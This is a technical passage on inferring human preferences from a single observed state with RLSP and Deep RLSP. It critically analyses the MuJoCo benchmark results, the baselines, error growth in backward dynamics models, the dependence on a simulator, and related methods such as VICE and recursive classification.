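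Here $\psi$ contains the features that predict one-step actions, $W$ is the distance between the states that action $a$ would lead to from $s_i$ and from $s_j$, and $c$ (not the same $c$ as in the VAE) sets how much the future counts. Two states are close if the same actions have similar effects in both, now and later. The encoder then learns features whose distances match $d$. In four navigation environments, agents that started from these features learned faster than those that started from reconstruction, contrastive or one-step features, and video backgrounds barely affected them. The agents were given the reward, so the experiments do not test whether the features help to infer one.

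Even this distance would probably miss the vase. If Alice can walk over it as easily as over bare floor, every action moves her in the same way whether the vase is whole or broken. One-step action prediction then doesn't need the vase, and looking further ahead adds nothing, so $d$ between the two rooms is zero. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step model may capture only some of the controllable features. Predicting the next state does require the vase, but it also requires the train. That still seems better for inferring preferences, because exact RLSP had features for the train's position and correctly gave them no weight. Deep RLSP might still assign a weight to an extra feature that depends on chance, as with the rain.

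### Letting people shape the features

None of these signals involves a person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) pretrains a shared encoder to predict changes of state and then freezes it, but points out that unlabelled data does not specify which features to preserve. Several recent projects get that information from people.

Dennler and colleagues collected the data for learning features as a by-product of a design task. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small home robot from a library of thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Each person tried about 73 of the options on the robot and ignored the rest. The researchers trained an encoder to place options that someone had tried close together, and far from those the same person had ignored. Then 42 new people ranked signals, and the researchers measured how well a linear reward on each set of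 features matched their preferences. Features learned using the exploratory choices did best in 13 of 15 tests. With eight features for sounds, the alignment score was 0.44 for a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained with those choices, 0.23 for a VAE trained without them and 0.27 for a large pretrained audio model.

The comparison is imperfect because the target changed with the encoder. The "true" preference in each test was the encoder's feature vector for the person's favourite signal. The results for head movements also don't fit the fear and excitement example well, because adding the VAE's reconstruction loss gave the best score at three of the five feature sizes.

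Asking people directly gives more control. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Julie Shah and Bobu, 2025) starts from features such as the distance to a stove and teaches the robot when each one matters. A person sees two states and picks the one that better respects a single feature, or calls them equal, as when the stove is off in both. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% better when only five to ten were available. Twelve people also taught it their own preferences in person. But answering these questions takes human effort, which learning from an observed state was supposed to save, and someone must still supply the original features.

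More detailed features can also make it harder to fit one reward to several people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's error into two parts, one from distinctions the features discard and one from forcing a single reward onto people who disagree. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In a shared house, an encoder that distinguishes a tidy desk from a bare one might reveal a disagreement that a coarser encoder would hide.

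### Are good features facts or values?

In 2019 Shah wrote that he was not sure whether features are more like empirical facts or more like values. The dynamics are clearly facts, so a capable system should learn them without help. Some ways of dividing up the world also seem so natural that a capable system would probably arrive at them. But Shah added that they might seem natural only because humans use them. He hoped to find out by running algorithms like RLSP in more realistic environments with features learned without supervision.

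If features only describe facts, better encoders will eventually supply them without extra work, and the robot will only have to infer the reward weights from Alice's room. But if features already contain values, the robot needs to learn something about people before it can interpret the room at all.

Results with large pretrained models may support learning features from facts less strongly than they first appear to. *DiT-Reward* (2026) froze an image generator and trained only a small network on top of it to predict which pictures people prefer. This extracted substantial information about preferences, although retraining the whole generator added another 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points. But the generator had learned from images paired with text, and people chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so its features may already reflect human interests. The random rollouts used to train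 Deep RLSP's encoder don't have this influence, but they come from robots in environments without vases, doors or cups.

The open cup suggests that features depend partly on facts about the world and partly on the person. A program could learn that a spill can ruin a laptop by predicting what happens next. But how close the cup can get before someone becomes nervous varies from person to person, and a program could not learn this from any amount of data about liquids and laptops.

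## How well does it recover behaviour from a few states?

In the 2021 conference paper by Lindner, Shah and colleagues, Deep RLSP usually recovered the gist of a behaviour from a single state, but its policies performed much worse than the policy that had produced the state. On some tasks, a baseline that ignores the past did better than Deep RLSP.

### The tests and the baselines

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on the inverted pendulum, the Cheetah and a third simulated robot, the Hopper, which has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and has to hop forward. For each robot, they trained a policy on the true reward and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP then had to infer the task from those states without access to the reward. The researchers also trained a Cheetah to run backward and tested Deep RLSP on its states.

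Each test used three random seeds, which set the networks' starting weights and the other random choices in training. Each run was scored by training a policy for longer on the inferred reward and measuring how much true reward the policy earned.

Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the task is a little easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state includes velocities. This helps a lot with running. According to Gymnasium, the Cheetah's reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and forward speed is one of the 17 numbers in its state. The observed state therefore contains almost exactly what the true reward measures, whereas a photograph of the Cheetah in mid-stride would show only its pose.

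The researchers compared Deep RLSP with three baselines. One is AverageFeatures, whose reward is

$$r(s) = \phi(s_0)^{\top}\phi(s)$$

With several observed states, it averages their features first. Waypoints compares a state with each observed state separately and uses the highest similarity score as the reward. The two methods are the same when there is only one observed state.

The third baseline, GAIL, comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It trains two networks against each other. One tries to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner tries to make this impossible. In this way, GAIL tries to match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

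$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later visits less weight. GAIL needs actions, so the researchers gave it the action that went with each observed state, while Deep RLSP received only the states.

### The scores

The table shows Deep RLSP's average scores from one observed state, each beside a reference score for the same task.

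| Task | Deep RLSP | Reference score | Deep RLSP as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pendulum | 303 (standard error 299) | 1,000, for keeping the pole up throughout | 30% |
| Running forward | 4,591 | 13,236, by the policy that supplied the state | 35% |
| Running backward | 5,730 | 12,443, by AverageFeatures | 46% |

A Cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 50 seconds. If we ignore the penalty for effort, a score of 13,236 means the Cheetah covered about 660 metres, at 13 metres per second. A score of 4,591 means it covered about 230 metres. The program therefore recovered the running behaviour, but its Cheetah ran at roughly a third of the original speed.

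The pendulum average is misleading because one of the three runs earned almost all the points. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* gives one point for each step in which the pole is within 0.2 radians of vertical, so no run can score below zero. Three such scores with a mean of 303 can have a standard error of at most 303, and only if one run earns all the points. The error was 299, so the best run must have scored about 900 and the other two about 8 between them. Deep RLSP balanced the pole for most of an episode once and dropped it almost immediately twice. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 1% and 91%. The pendulum was also the task for which the researchers had added an expert's behaviour to the training data.

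The other tasks also used only three seeds, so a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, instead of the usual two. Giving Deep RLSP ten or fifty states raised the Cheetah's scores and made them more consistent, but the Cheetah still ran much more slowly than the original.

GAIL balanced the pendulum perfectly but did not learn a good policy for the Cheetah or the Hopper, even though it was given actions as well as states. One would expect this with so little data. A single state and action give an occupancy measure with one entry, which a learner could match exactly only by staying in that state forever. That is nearly the right way to balance a pole, but it is impossible for a runner. Ho and Ermon warn that exact matching would keep the learner away from every state missing from its examples. GAIL relaxes this requirement, but they designed it for whole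 trajectories, so its failure here doesn't show that Deep RLSP is better at imitation in general.

### Why a method that ignores the past ran faster

AverageFeatures scored 12,443 for running backward, more than twice Deep RLSP's score. But it failed on the pendulum, most of the gridworlds and the more complex skills described below.

AverageFeatures' success at running is fairly easy to explain if we treat the 17 numbers in the Cheetah's state as the features. If the observed Cheetah is moving at −13 metres per second, AverageFeatures gives speed a weight of −13, so a robot moving backward at 10 metres per second earns 130 per step from this feature, and one moving backward at 5 earns 65. The other velocities also get weights, which depend on the part of the stride the state shows. But over a complete stride, each joint returns to its starting angle, so its angular velocity averages zero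 and adds nothing to the total reward. The average joint angles affect the reward, but their weights are mostly below about 1, so changing an angle by half a radian is usually worth less than half a point per step. The best policy is therefore to run backward as fast as possible.

(The torso is an exception, because it can keep turning in the same direction. If the observed state caught the Cheetah pitching forward, AverageFeatures would also give the robot a reason to turn somersaults.)

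The actual features were the thirty latent numbers from the encoder, so this explanation applies only if the encoder represented speed roughly linearly. The high score suggests that it did. Deep RLSP used a weighted sum of the same kind of features, so it could have found an equally good reward. Its lower score suggests that it gave other features too much weight relative to speed, perhaps because of errors in the inverse models or noise in the rollouts.

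The same arithmetic hurts AverageFeatures on the pendulum. In Gym's *Inverted Pendulum*, the state consists of four numbers, which all start each episode within about 0.01 of zero and stay close to zero while the pole is well balanced. If the observed pole leans 0.01 radians to the right, AverageFeatures gives the angle a weight of 0.01, so the reward increases as the pole leans further right. Multiplying the weights by a thousand doesn't help, because the program still gets the most reward by letting the pole lean.

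The problem is that a weighted sum measures resemblance differently from distance. The two are related by

$$-\|\phi(s) - \phi(s_0)\|^2 = 2\,\phi(s_0)^{\top}\phi(s) - \|\phi(s)\|^2 - \|\phi(s_0)\|^2$$

AverageFeatures keeps only the first term on the right and drops the second, which would penalise a pole for leaning too far. With the four numbers as features, a reward for being close to the observed state would favour balancing without any simulation of the past. The failure of AverageFeatures on the pendulum is therefore weak evidence that simulating the past is necessary there. But closeness would be a poor reward for running, because the Cheetah would lose reward whenever it moved on to the next part of its stride.

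The gridworlds are stronger evidence, because neither kind of resemblance works in all of them. Most of their features are counts or yes-or-no values, which cannot be negative, so AverageFeatures cannot give a negative weight to broken vases or broken trains. The 2019 deviation penalty, which was based on closeness, protected the vase but not the toy train, while Deep RLSP protected both.

Resemblance to the observed state is enough when that state directly shows what someone wants and more of it is always better, as with speed. The past matters when the state also contains things that would have been there anyway, or when the person wanted to prevent something. For example, the learner will treat a moving train as just as important as an intact vase unless it considers what would have happened if Alice had acted differently.

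Waypoints did worse than AverageFeatures with the Cheetah. Averaging states from different parts of the stride tends to cancel the joint velocities and leave the speed that the states share. Waypoints may have done worse because it matches one state at a time, so the joint velocities don't cancel.

### Two ways to score the Hopper

The Hopper looked better in its videos than in its scores. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, at each step the robot earns one point for being "healthy", plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode can last 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, but it ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

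These rules favour standing still. A Hopper that never moves can earn nearly 1,000 points, while one that moves at 2 metres per second and falls after 50 steps earns about 150. Deep RLSP's policies hopped but often fell, which ended the episode early. GAIL's policies stood still or fell over slowly, and scored higher.

The researchers therefore scored the same policies again in a version where a fall reduced the reward but did not end the episode. Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures both did much better under these rules. Neither scoring is clearly right. The original rules hide that Deep RLSP had inferred that the task was hopping, but the new rules penalise falls only lightly, and frequent falls would matter a great deal for a real robot. The second scoring also does not show that simulating the past was useful, because AverageFeatures improved too.

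### Balancing and jumping

A programmer can easily write a reward for running forward without inferring it, so the researchers also tested behaviours that are hard to specify. They used DADS, an algorithm that finds distinct behaviours with predictable results without a reward. They chose two of the skills it found for the Cheetah, balancing on its front leg and moving forward in big leaps.

The researchers judged the results from videos because there was no true reward to measure. Given one state from the balancing skill, Deep RLSP produced a Cheetah that stayed tipped forward on its front leg. Lindner and Shah say that its head sometimes touches the ground and that it doesn't seem particularly good at balancing, but that it has clearly learned the broad outline of the skill. Their description seems fair, although the researchers judging the videos had also designed the method and knew which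 skill they were looking for.

AverageFeatures failed to reproduce the skills. This is probably the most useful comparison in the paper, since someone might want to use the method to learn behaviours like these. Balancing requires a particular tilt rather than as much tilt as possible, so a reward that grows in proportion to tilt could make the Cheetah fall over. Deep RLSP's reward is also a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weights according to what the resulting policy does. If the Cheetah tips too far in the forward rollouts, the next update can reduce the reward for tipping.

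The researchers also tried to measure similarity with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the original skill from the copy. The longer it takes to learn the difference, the more alike the two should be. The results were inconclusive. One weakness of this test is that a discriminator can use differences that hardly matter to a viewer. Suppose one joint angle differs by two degrees on average between the original and the copy, and varies with a standard deviation of one degree in each. A discriminator could correctly tell which skill produced a single state 84% of the time, and which produced a set of ten independent states 99.9% of the time, although a person might see no difference in the videos.

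### Optimising the inferred reward harder

For the skills, the researchers looked at the policy that Deep RLSP learned along with its reward. Training a policy for longer on the final reward made the behaviour worse. If the reward had described balancing well, more training should have improved the balancing.

Deep RLSP keeps updating the reward while it trains the policy, so the policy has little time to exploit errors in any one version. With longer training on a fixed reward, the policy can learn to earn more of that reward through behaviour that doesn't resemble the skill. The good videos are therefore stronger evidence that the combined procedure works than that the final reward weights describe what the original policy was doing.

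This matters most if the learner cannot copy the demonstrator's movements. In the 2021 tests, the learner could use the policy directly because it had the same body as the demonstrator. Lindner and Shah point out that this would not be the case in a realistic application. A wheeled robot in Alice's kitchen could not use a policy that moves her arms and legs, so it would need the reward and would have to optimise it with its own actions.

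### What the tests left out

All the observed states came from policies trained with soft actor-critic, not from people. These policies probably fit the Boltzmann-rational assumption better than most people would. A person who forgets things, changes her mind or follows a habit could leave a state that is harder to interpret.

The continuous tests also did not involve lasting effects of past actions, such as apples that someone has put in a basket. Inferring that a Cheetah moving at 13 metres per second is trying to run is a different problem from inferring why someone moved the apples.

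Imitation also avoids the trouble caused when the inferred reward is higher for the observed state, which Shah calls "status quo bias". The bias helps a Cheetah that copies a runner, because it should return to something like that state in every stride, but it can hinder a household robot, which usually has to change something.

### Replications and later methods

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the MuJoCo results. The *deep-rlsp* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists May 2021 as the date of the last change to the researchers' code. Other programmers had made six forks, or modifiable copies, by May 2025. This activity shows little sign of further development, though someone may have rerun the experiments without publishing the results.

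Researchers have continued to use the same robots to study imitation from states without actions, usually with much more data. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) had already adapted GAIL to learn without actions by comparing pairs of successive states. The 2021 comparison did not include this method, which could not have used isolated states. Deep RLSP has to infer what came before a state, which a pair shows directly.

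*LS-IQ* (2023) learned from as little as one complete trajectory of states in tests on the Cheetah and the Hopper. Its expert Cheetah scored about 12,300, close to the 13,236 scored by the policy in the Deep RLSP tests. But a full Cheetah trajectory contains 1,000 states, or 17,000 numbers, compared with 17 in a single observed state. *IL-SOAR* (2025) also tested a single trajectory, with and without actions. The results were comparable to those from sixteen trajectories, although the differences were larger for two more complex robots when it had only the states.

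Some tasks remain hard even with more information. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) matched the expert on five of six simulated control tasks using states alone. On the sixth, making a humanoid sit, none of the methods reached the expert's level. On the task of making a cheetah run, a rival adversarial method learned faster at first, but its performance swung widely after two million steps.

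*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) tested imitation with gaps in the record. It used an existing benchmark that combines 1,000 expert states with a larger dataset of states and actions, which includes 200 expert trajectories and a million random steps. The new tests removed steps from the larger dataset at regular intervals, in the most severe case every second step. The paper notes that the Hopper's state omits its horizontal position, so an expert's states approximately repeat as it hops. A short past is therefore more informative for the Hopper than for Alice, whose earlier actions may have been quite different from her last one.

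The closest later approach may be *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), though it starts from a whole demonstration rather than a few states. Like the cruder AverageFeatures, it rewards the learner for being near the expert's states, but its measure of nearness accounts for the dynamics. The paper criticises earlier methods for sometimes overlooking the dynamics and for giving rewards too rarely to guide learning.

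*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) still uses both the Hopper and the Cheetah robots, and its teachers are again trained policies, not people.

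## How far into the past can a learned model reach?

Deep RLSP's reported results come from simulating up to 10 steps of the past. Lindner and Shah also tried horizons of up to 30 steps, or a second and a half of the Cheetah's motion, and the results were worse. In the simulated pasts, the first 10 steps seemed reasonable, but the errors grew much larger between 10 and 30 steps. They suspect that small mistakes in the inverse dynamics model build up from one step to the next.

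This is probably right, but longer rollouts also make the estimated slope noisier, and the inverse policy makes mistakes too. A more direct test would be to run a policy forward for 30 steps in the simulator, record everything, then give the inverse dynamics model the last state and the true actions and measure how far its guesses drift from the record.

The Cheetah that learned to balance on its front leg sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell onto its back. Lindner and Shah suspect that a horizon of ten steps is too short to produce behaviour that stays stable for longer than half a second.

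### How small errors grow

A backward rollout uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Suppose the model's error on a single step is at most $\varepsilon$, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$. Each step then multiplies the existing error by up to $L$ and adds up to $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

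Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound for forward models, including models of stochastic environments. They also show that the error can reach the bound if the model is deterministic and linear. *ATLAS* (2026) derives the same bound for a recent world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The same algebra applies to predicting backward in time if each state and action have only one possible predecessor. But it assumes the actions are known, and Deep RLSP has to guess them too.

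The table uses an error of 0.01 per step.

| Stretching factor $L$ | Largest error after 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 | 0.43 | 87 |

If the numbers in a state typically vary by about 1, the inferred past is still recognisable with an error of 0.43 but not with an error of 87. Lindner and Shah clipped their network's outputs to the range it had seen in training, so its errors could not keep growing this fast. The factor of 1.3 is only an illustration. The Cheetah's real factor would vary with its motion and probably be highest around collisions with the ground.

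### Why backward can be harder than forward

The first and last rows of the table can describe the same object. Suppose a puck slides across a floor and keeps 77% of its speed at each step. Two pucks whose speeds differ by 1 will differ by only 0.07 ten steps later, because friction slows both. Friction also shrinks the earlier errors of a model that predicts the puck's motion forward. A backward model has to undo the friction, so it multiplies its errors by 1.3 at each step.

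In principle, the puck's present speed still determines its past speed, but recovering speeds from further back requires more precision. To know the speed 30 steps ago to within 0.1, the learner needs the present speed to within 0.00004. Lindner and Shah added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to their network's training data to make the network more robust. Such training does little to teach the network to distinguish states that differ by much less than 0.001, and a difference of 0.001 in the puck's present speed corresponds to a difference of 2.6 in its speed 30 steps ago.

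Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) made the best measurements of this asymmetry for the Cheetah in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*. They trained forward and backward networks of the same design on recorded robot motion and compared the networks' one-step mean squared errors. The Walker is another simulated robot and has two legs.

| Robot and source of the data | Forward error | Backward error |
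|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random actions | 0.13 | 1.42 |
| Cheetah, partly trained policy | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Hopper, random actions | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Walker, random actions | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The first row is the closest match to Deep RLSP, which also trained its inverse dynamics on random behaviour. In that row, the squared error is eleven times as large backward as forward, so a typical error is more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues conclude that backward models are about as accurate as forward ones, which is true of the Hopper but clearly not of the Cheetah. They went back only one step for the Cheetah and the Walker, and five for everything else. Lindner and Shah went back ten, though with a much larger network that may have been more accurate.

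A pendulum that conserves energy is close to the best case for reversal. *LeHami* (2026) tests a world model with built-in symplectic structure, a property of frictionless mechanics that keeps different states from merging. From a picture taken mid-swing, the model recovered the pendulum's earlier angles as accurately as it predicted later ones. Its estimates of earlier velocities were more accurate than both baselines' up to 20 steps back for the energy-conserving pendulum, but only up to ten for a motor-driven one. In the motor-driven case, the model also received the torques, which Deep RLSP would have had to estimate.

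### When several pasts lead to one state

Friction eventually stops the puck completely, and then even an exact measurement of its state can't show how fast it was moving. A model that predicts an average then goes wrong, as it did with the half-broken vase. Suppose Alice drops a marble into a bowl, either from the left or from the right, and the robot finds it at rest at the bottom. The average of the two pasts is a marble that was at the bottom all along, so the model misses that Alice dropped it.

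The obvious remedy is a model that can propose several different predecessors. Lindner and Shah tried this, replacing the inverse dynamics network with a mixture density network, the type they used for the inverse policy, but performance did not improve. They suspect this is because the inverse dynamics in MuJoCo are almost deterministic. If so, the Cheetah's main problem is growing errors rather than an ambiguous past, and a mixture does not stop errors from growing. We can infer little from this result about marbles or apples.

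As in the vase world, if an event is irreversible, the past is easier to recover when the event has not happened yet and harder when it has. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a way to detect such events from recorded trajectories, by measuring the fraction of times one state comes after another rather than before it. A fraction near 0.5 means the two states have no consistent order, and a fraction near 1 means the change is essentially irreversible. A learner could use this fraction to decide which parts of a room it can trace back with one prediction and which need several.

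A program can also check a backward step by running it forward. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for pairs of tasks that are each other's reverse. Playing one task backward with the sign of every action flipped fails if the robot touches anything, so the method learns which action would reverse each movement. It then uses a forward model to discard reversed movements that the dynamics do not allow. Deep RLSP could similarly use its simulator to drop any backward rollout that does not return to its starting state when run forward. But this check is least strict where the past is hardest to infer, because different pasts there lead to nearly the same present. For the puck, an error of 1 in the guessed speed ten steps ago changes the present speed by only 0.07.

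### What happened without the simulator

Deep RLSP uses its simulator to train the policy, run the forward rollouts and correct the transitions it stores. Lindner and Shah tried to replace the simulator with two kinds of learned model. The first was a forward dynamics model, learned from the same initial rollouts as the inverse model. The second was a recurrent state-space model, which summarises a series of observations in a learned state and predicts how that state will change. It would be useful when one observation does not show everything, for instance because a cupboard is closed.

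In both attempts, the inferred reward and the policy worked inside the learned model but not in the actual environment. The existing recurrent models were also too brittle to learn the dynamics reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the general problem model exploitation: the more a program plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the flaws. For Deep RLSP, this would also distort the inference, because the forward rollouts are supposed to show what Alice would do in the real world.

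Without a simulator, the robot therefore has to practise in the real environment. The Cheetah needed 10,000 steps of practice for each new reward, so a hundred updates would take a million steps, or about 14 hours of continuous motion. Some robots could manage that, but an early guess at the reward gives the robot no reason to spare the vase, so it could break vases while practising. The forward rollouts are a bigger obstacle, because each has to start from an earlier state that the backward models have just proposed. A simulator can be set to such a state directly, but nobody could physically rearrange a real kitchen to match 200 of them after every update.

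As tested, the method works only where an accurate simulator already exists. Lindner and Shah hoped that better learned models would remove this requirement. They also reported that good enough inverse models were hard to train even with the simulator, and called this a possible barrier to practical use.

### Other programs that generate pasts

Several other methods generate pasts for different purposes. *Recall Traces* is the closest in design to Deep RLSP, as both use a backward policy and a model that predicts the previous state. It generated traces of 20 steps for the Cheetah and 50 for the Ant, a four-legged robot. These lengths do not show that its model was more accurate, because a bad trace does less harm when an agent only imitates it and keeps practising in the real environment. The paper warns that longer traces are increasingly likely to differ from anything the agent could do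 from its starting state. The model also learned from the agent's most successful trajectories, so it would need retraining on those of a simulated Alice, with weights $\theta$, before it could generate her pasts.

Wang and colleagues generate short backward trajectories for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. A forward model may lead the program into places the recordings never covered, where it can predict rewards that do not exist. A backward trajectory always ends in a recorded state. In one maze with unseen walls, the method scored 139.5 with backward trajectories and 8.1 with forward ones. But the method picks past actions for their variety, in some tasks completely at random. To infer preferences from these pasts, a learner would have to weight each one by its probability for an Alice with weights $\theta$.

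Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019), in *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning*, avoid chaining predictions by training a model to generate an earlier state and action from a given state in a single jump. In the simulated tasks, the jump was ten steps back on average. The model represents a distribution of possible predecessors, so it doesn't have to average the left side of the bowl with the right. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) applies the same idea forward in time. In a simulated moon landing, predicting several steps ahead directly was more accurate than chaining single steps.

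One experiment by Schroecker and colleagues comes close to learning from an observed state. A simulated robot arm had to put a peg into a hole whose angle varied. The program received 25 complete demonstrations, every tenth state of each, or only the 25 final states. It succeeded about equally often in all three cases, and learned to insert the peg faster from the final states alone because it did not have to copy the demonstrator's route. GAIL became very unstable when it had only final states. The task does not test whether a program can separate intention from accident, because a peg in a hole is plainly the goal.

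The program learned a policy, not a reward, but its jumps could in principle supply the pasts that RLSP needs. RLSP's slope for a trajectory is the sum of $g$, the change in expected feature counts, over Alice's choices. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_{-k}(s_{-k}, a_{-k}) \mid s_0, \theta\,\big]$$

The learner therefore needs a state and action from each step back, but these pairs do not have to come from the same trajectory. In the two-step vase world with $\theta = 0$ and a broken vase, the choice two steps back contributes 0.25 and the choice one step back 0.17, which add up to the exact slope of 0.42. This version would also keep the correction for luck that Deep RLSP leaves out. Schroecker and colleagues' model draws the number of steps at random, so it would have to be changed to take that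 number as an input. It would also have to be retrained whenever $\theta$ changed, and calculating $g$ would still require looking forward.

Diffusion models offer another way to avoid the chain. They start with a trajectory of random noise and refine all its steps together. To generate pasts, a program would fix the last state at $s_0$ and let the model fill in the rest. An error at one step then doesn't simply pass to the step before. However, fixing the last state only approximates the true distribution of pasts. The model also reproduces the kind of behaviour in its training data, so for RLSP the program would need to retrain it or adjust its samples for every new $\theta$.

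### Newer world models

World models have improved since the recurrent one failed in 2021, and some now learn to predict backward. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a robot's world model to predict the previous state as well as the next one. It uses the backward predictions only during training, to improve the learned features, and the robot still plans forward.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) explains why this training might help. A forward world model can perform well even if two different situations lead to the same encoded features one step later, but no backward model could determine from those features which situation had occurred. The paper adds a network that reconstructs the previous features from the current ones and the action. If the network's error is always below $\varepsilon$, and it stretches distances by at most a factor of $\ell$, two earlier states a distance $d$ apart must lead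 to features at least $(d - 2\varepsilon)/\ell$ apart. Features trained this way would suit a version of Deep RLSP that works entirely inside a learned model. They cannot restore information that the environment's dynamics have erased, such as which side the marble came from.

For such cases, *AI in a vat* (2025) describes how to calculate a probability for every possible past state instead of running the world in reverse. The calculation works even for many world models that have no reversible version. But it needs a sequence of actions and their outcomes, and Alice's room provides only one state. The calculation also stores a number for every pair of states, which limits it to small worlds.

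These projects use backward reasoning to predict, plan or analyse a model, rather than to infer a reward. *Rollback* (2026) does not infer a reward either. It improves a robot's policy inside a learned video model by returning to an earlier decision, trying other actions and comparing the outcomes, while real trajectories keep correcting the model. That correction might help with the exploitation that Lindner and Shah ran into. The rewinding would not help with Alice's past, because the program returns to earlier moments by restoring saved copies. If a robot had saved copies of Alice's afternoon, it would already have observed her actions and could use ordinary IRL.

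## Can preferences be read from states without simulating the past?

Several methods learn from states without modelling how those states came about, so they need no backward models. AverageFeatures is the crudest. The more successful ones get the missing information from a person who labels certain states as successes, from many other arranged rooms, or from the text and pictures used to train large models.

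### Learning from examples of success

Someone who wants a robot to open a drawer can give it pictures of open drawers, without demonstrating the movement or even knowing how the robot could do it. A simple approach is to train a classifier, a network that estimates whether a state came from her examples or from a set of random states, and use its output as the reward. But the robot may find states that the classifier wrongly accepts because its training data contained nothing like them.

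*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem by retraining the classifier as the robot learns. It uses the robot's current behaviour as negative examples, so a trick that fools the classifier soon becomes a negative example. Deep RLSP's forward rollouts have a similar role, but VICE compares the robot's behaviour with labelled successes instead of a simulated past. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

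| Task | Success states supplied | Fixed classifier | VICE | Reward of 1 at the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a spot with the four-legged Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The Ant started three metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. VICE did better than the real reward on two tasks, probably because the real reward is zero until the robot arrives, whereas a classifier can also reward partial progress. (The Ant's results varied a lot between runs.)

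VICE also needs a specification of whether success must hold at every step or at any one step. In one test, the Cheetah had to reach a target, and its closest approach averaged 2.01 when the objective required success at every step and 0.97 when any one step was enough. An observed state doesn't show which requirement applies, for example that a vase should stay whole throughout while a basket needs to be filled only once.

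Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, dispense with the separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to predict whether taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to success later. "Later" means at a random future time, with a probability of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta}$ for the time $\Delta$ steps ahead. The aim is for the classifier's odds to equal the probability of success at that time:

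$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p(\text{success later} \mid s,a)$$

A standard classifier would achieve this by maximising

$$p(\text{success later})\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs that lead to success}}\big[\ln C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ln(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

The learner has no list of state-action pairs that lead to success. It has only the success examples and a record of ordinary transitions. But by Bayes' rule, it can use all the pairs in the record if it weights each by its probability of later success. That probability has two parts. With weight $1-\gamma$ it is the chance that the present state is already a success, which the examples help to estimate. With weight $\gamma$ it is the chance of success from the next state $s'$ onward, for which the learner uses the classifier's own current prediction. The objective becomes

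$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[\ln C(s^*,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\gamma w \ln C(s,a) + \ln(1-C(s,a))\big], \qquad w = \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

where $s^*$ is a success example and the policy supplies the actions $a$ at $s^*$ and $a'$ at $s'$. The first term raises $C$ on the success examples. The last lowers it on ordinary transitions, and the middle one raises it again where the next state looks promising. The policy meanwhile learns to pick actions with a high $C$. (RCE leaves out the overall success rate, which it doesn't know. This rescales all the odds equally and doesn't change which action looks best.)

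Suppose an open drawer always counts as success and stays open, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The odds for an open drawer satisfy $x = 0.1 + 0.9x$, so they equal 1. One step before the drawer opens they are 0.9, and two steps before, 0.81. These odds give $C$ values of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45, so the policy moves towards the open drawer. This is a kind of backward reasoning about how the robot could reach success rather than about what a person did.

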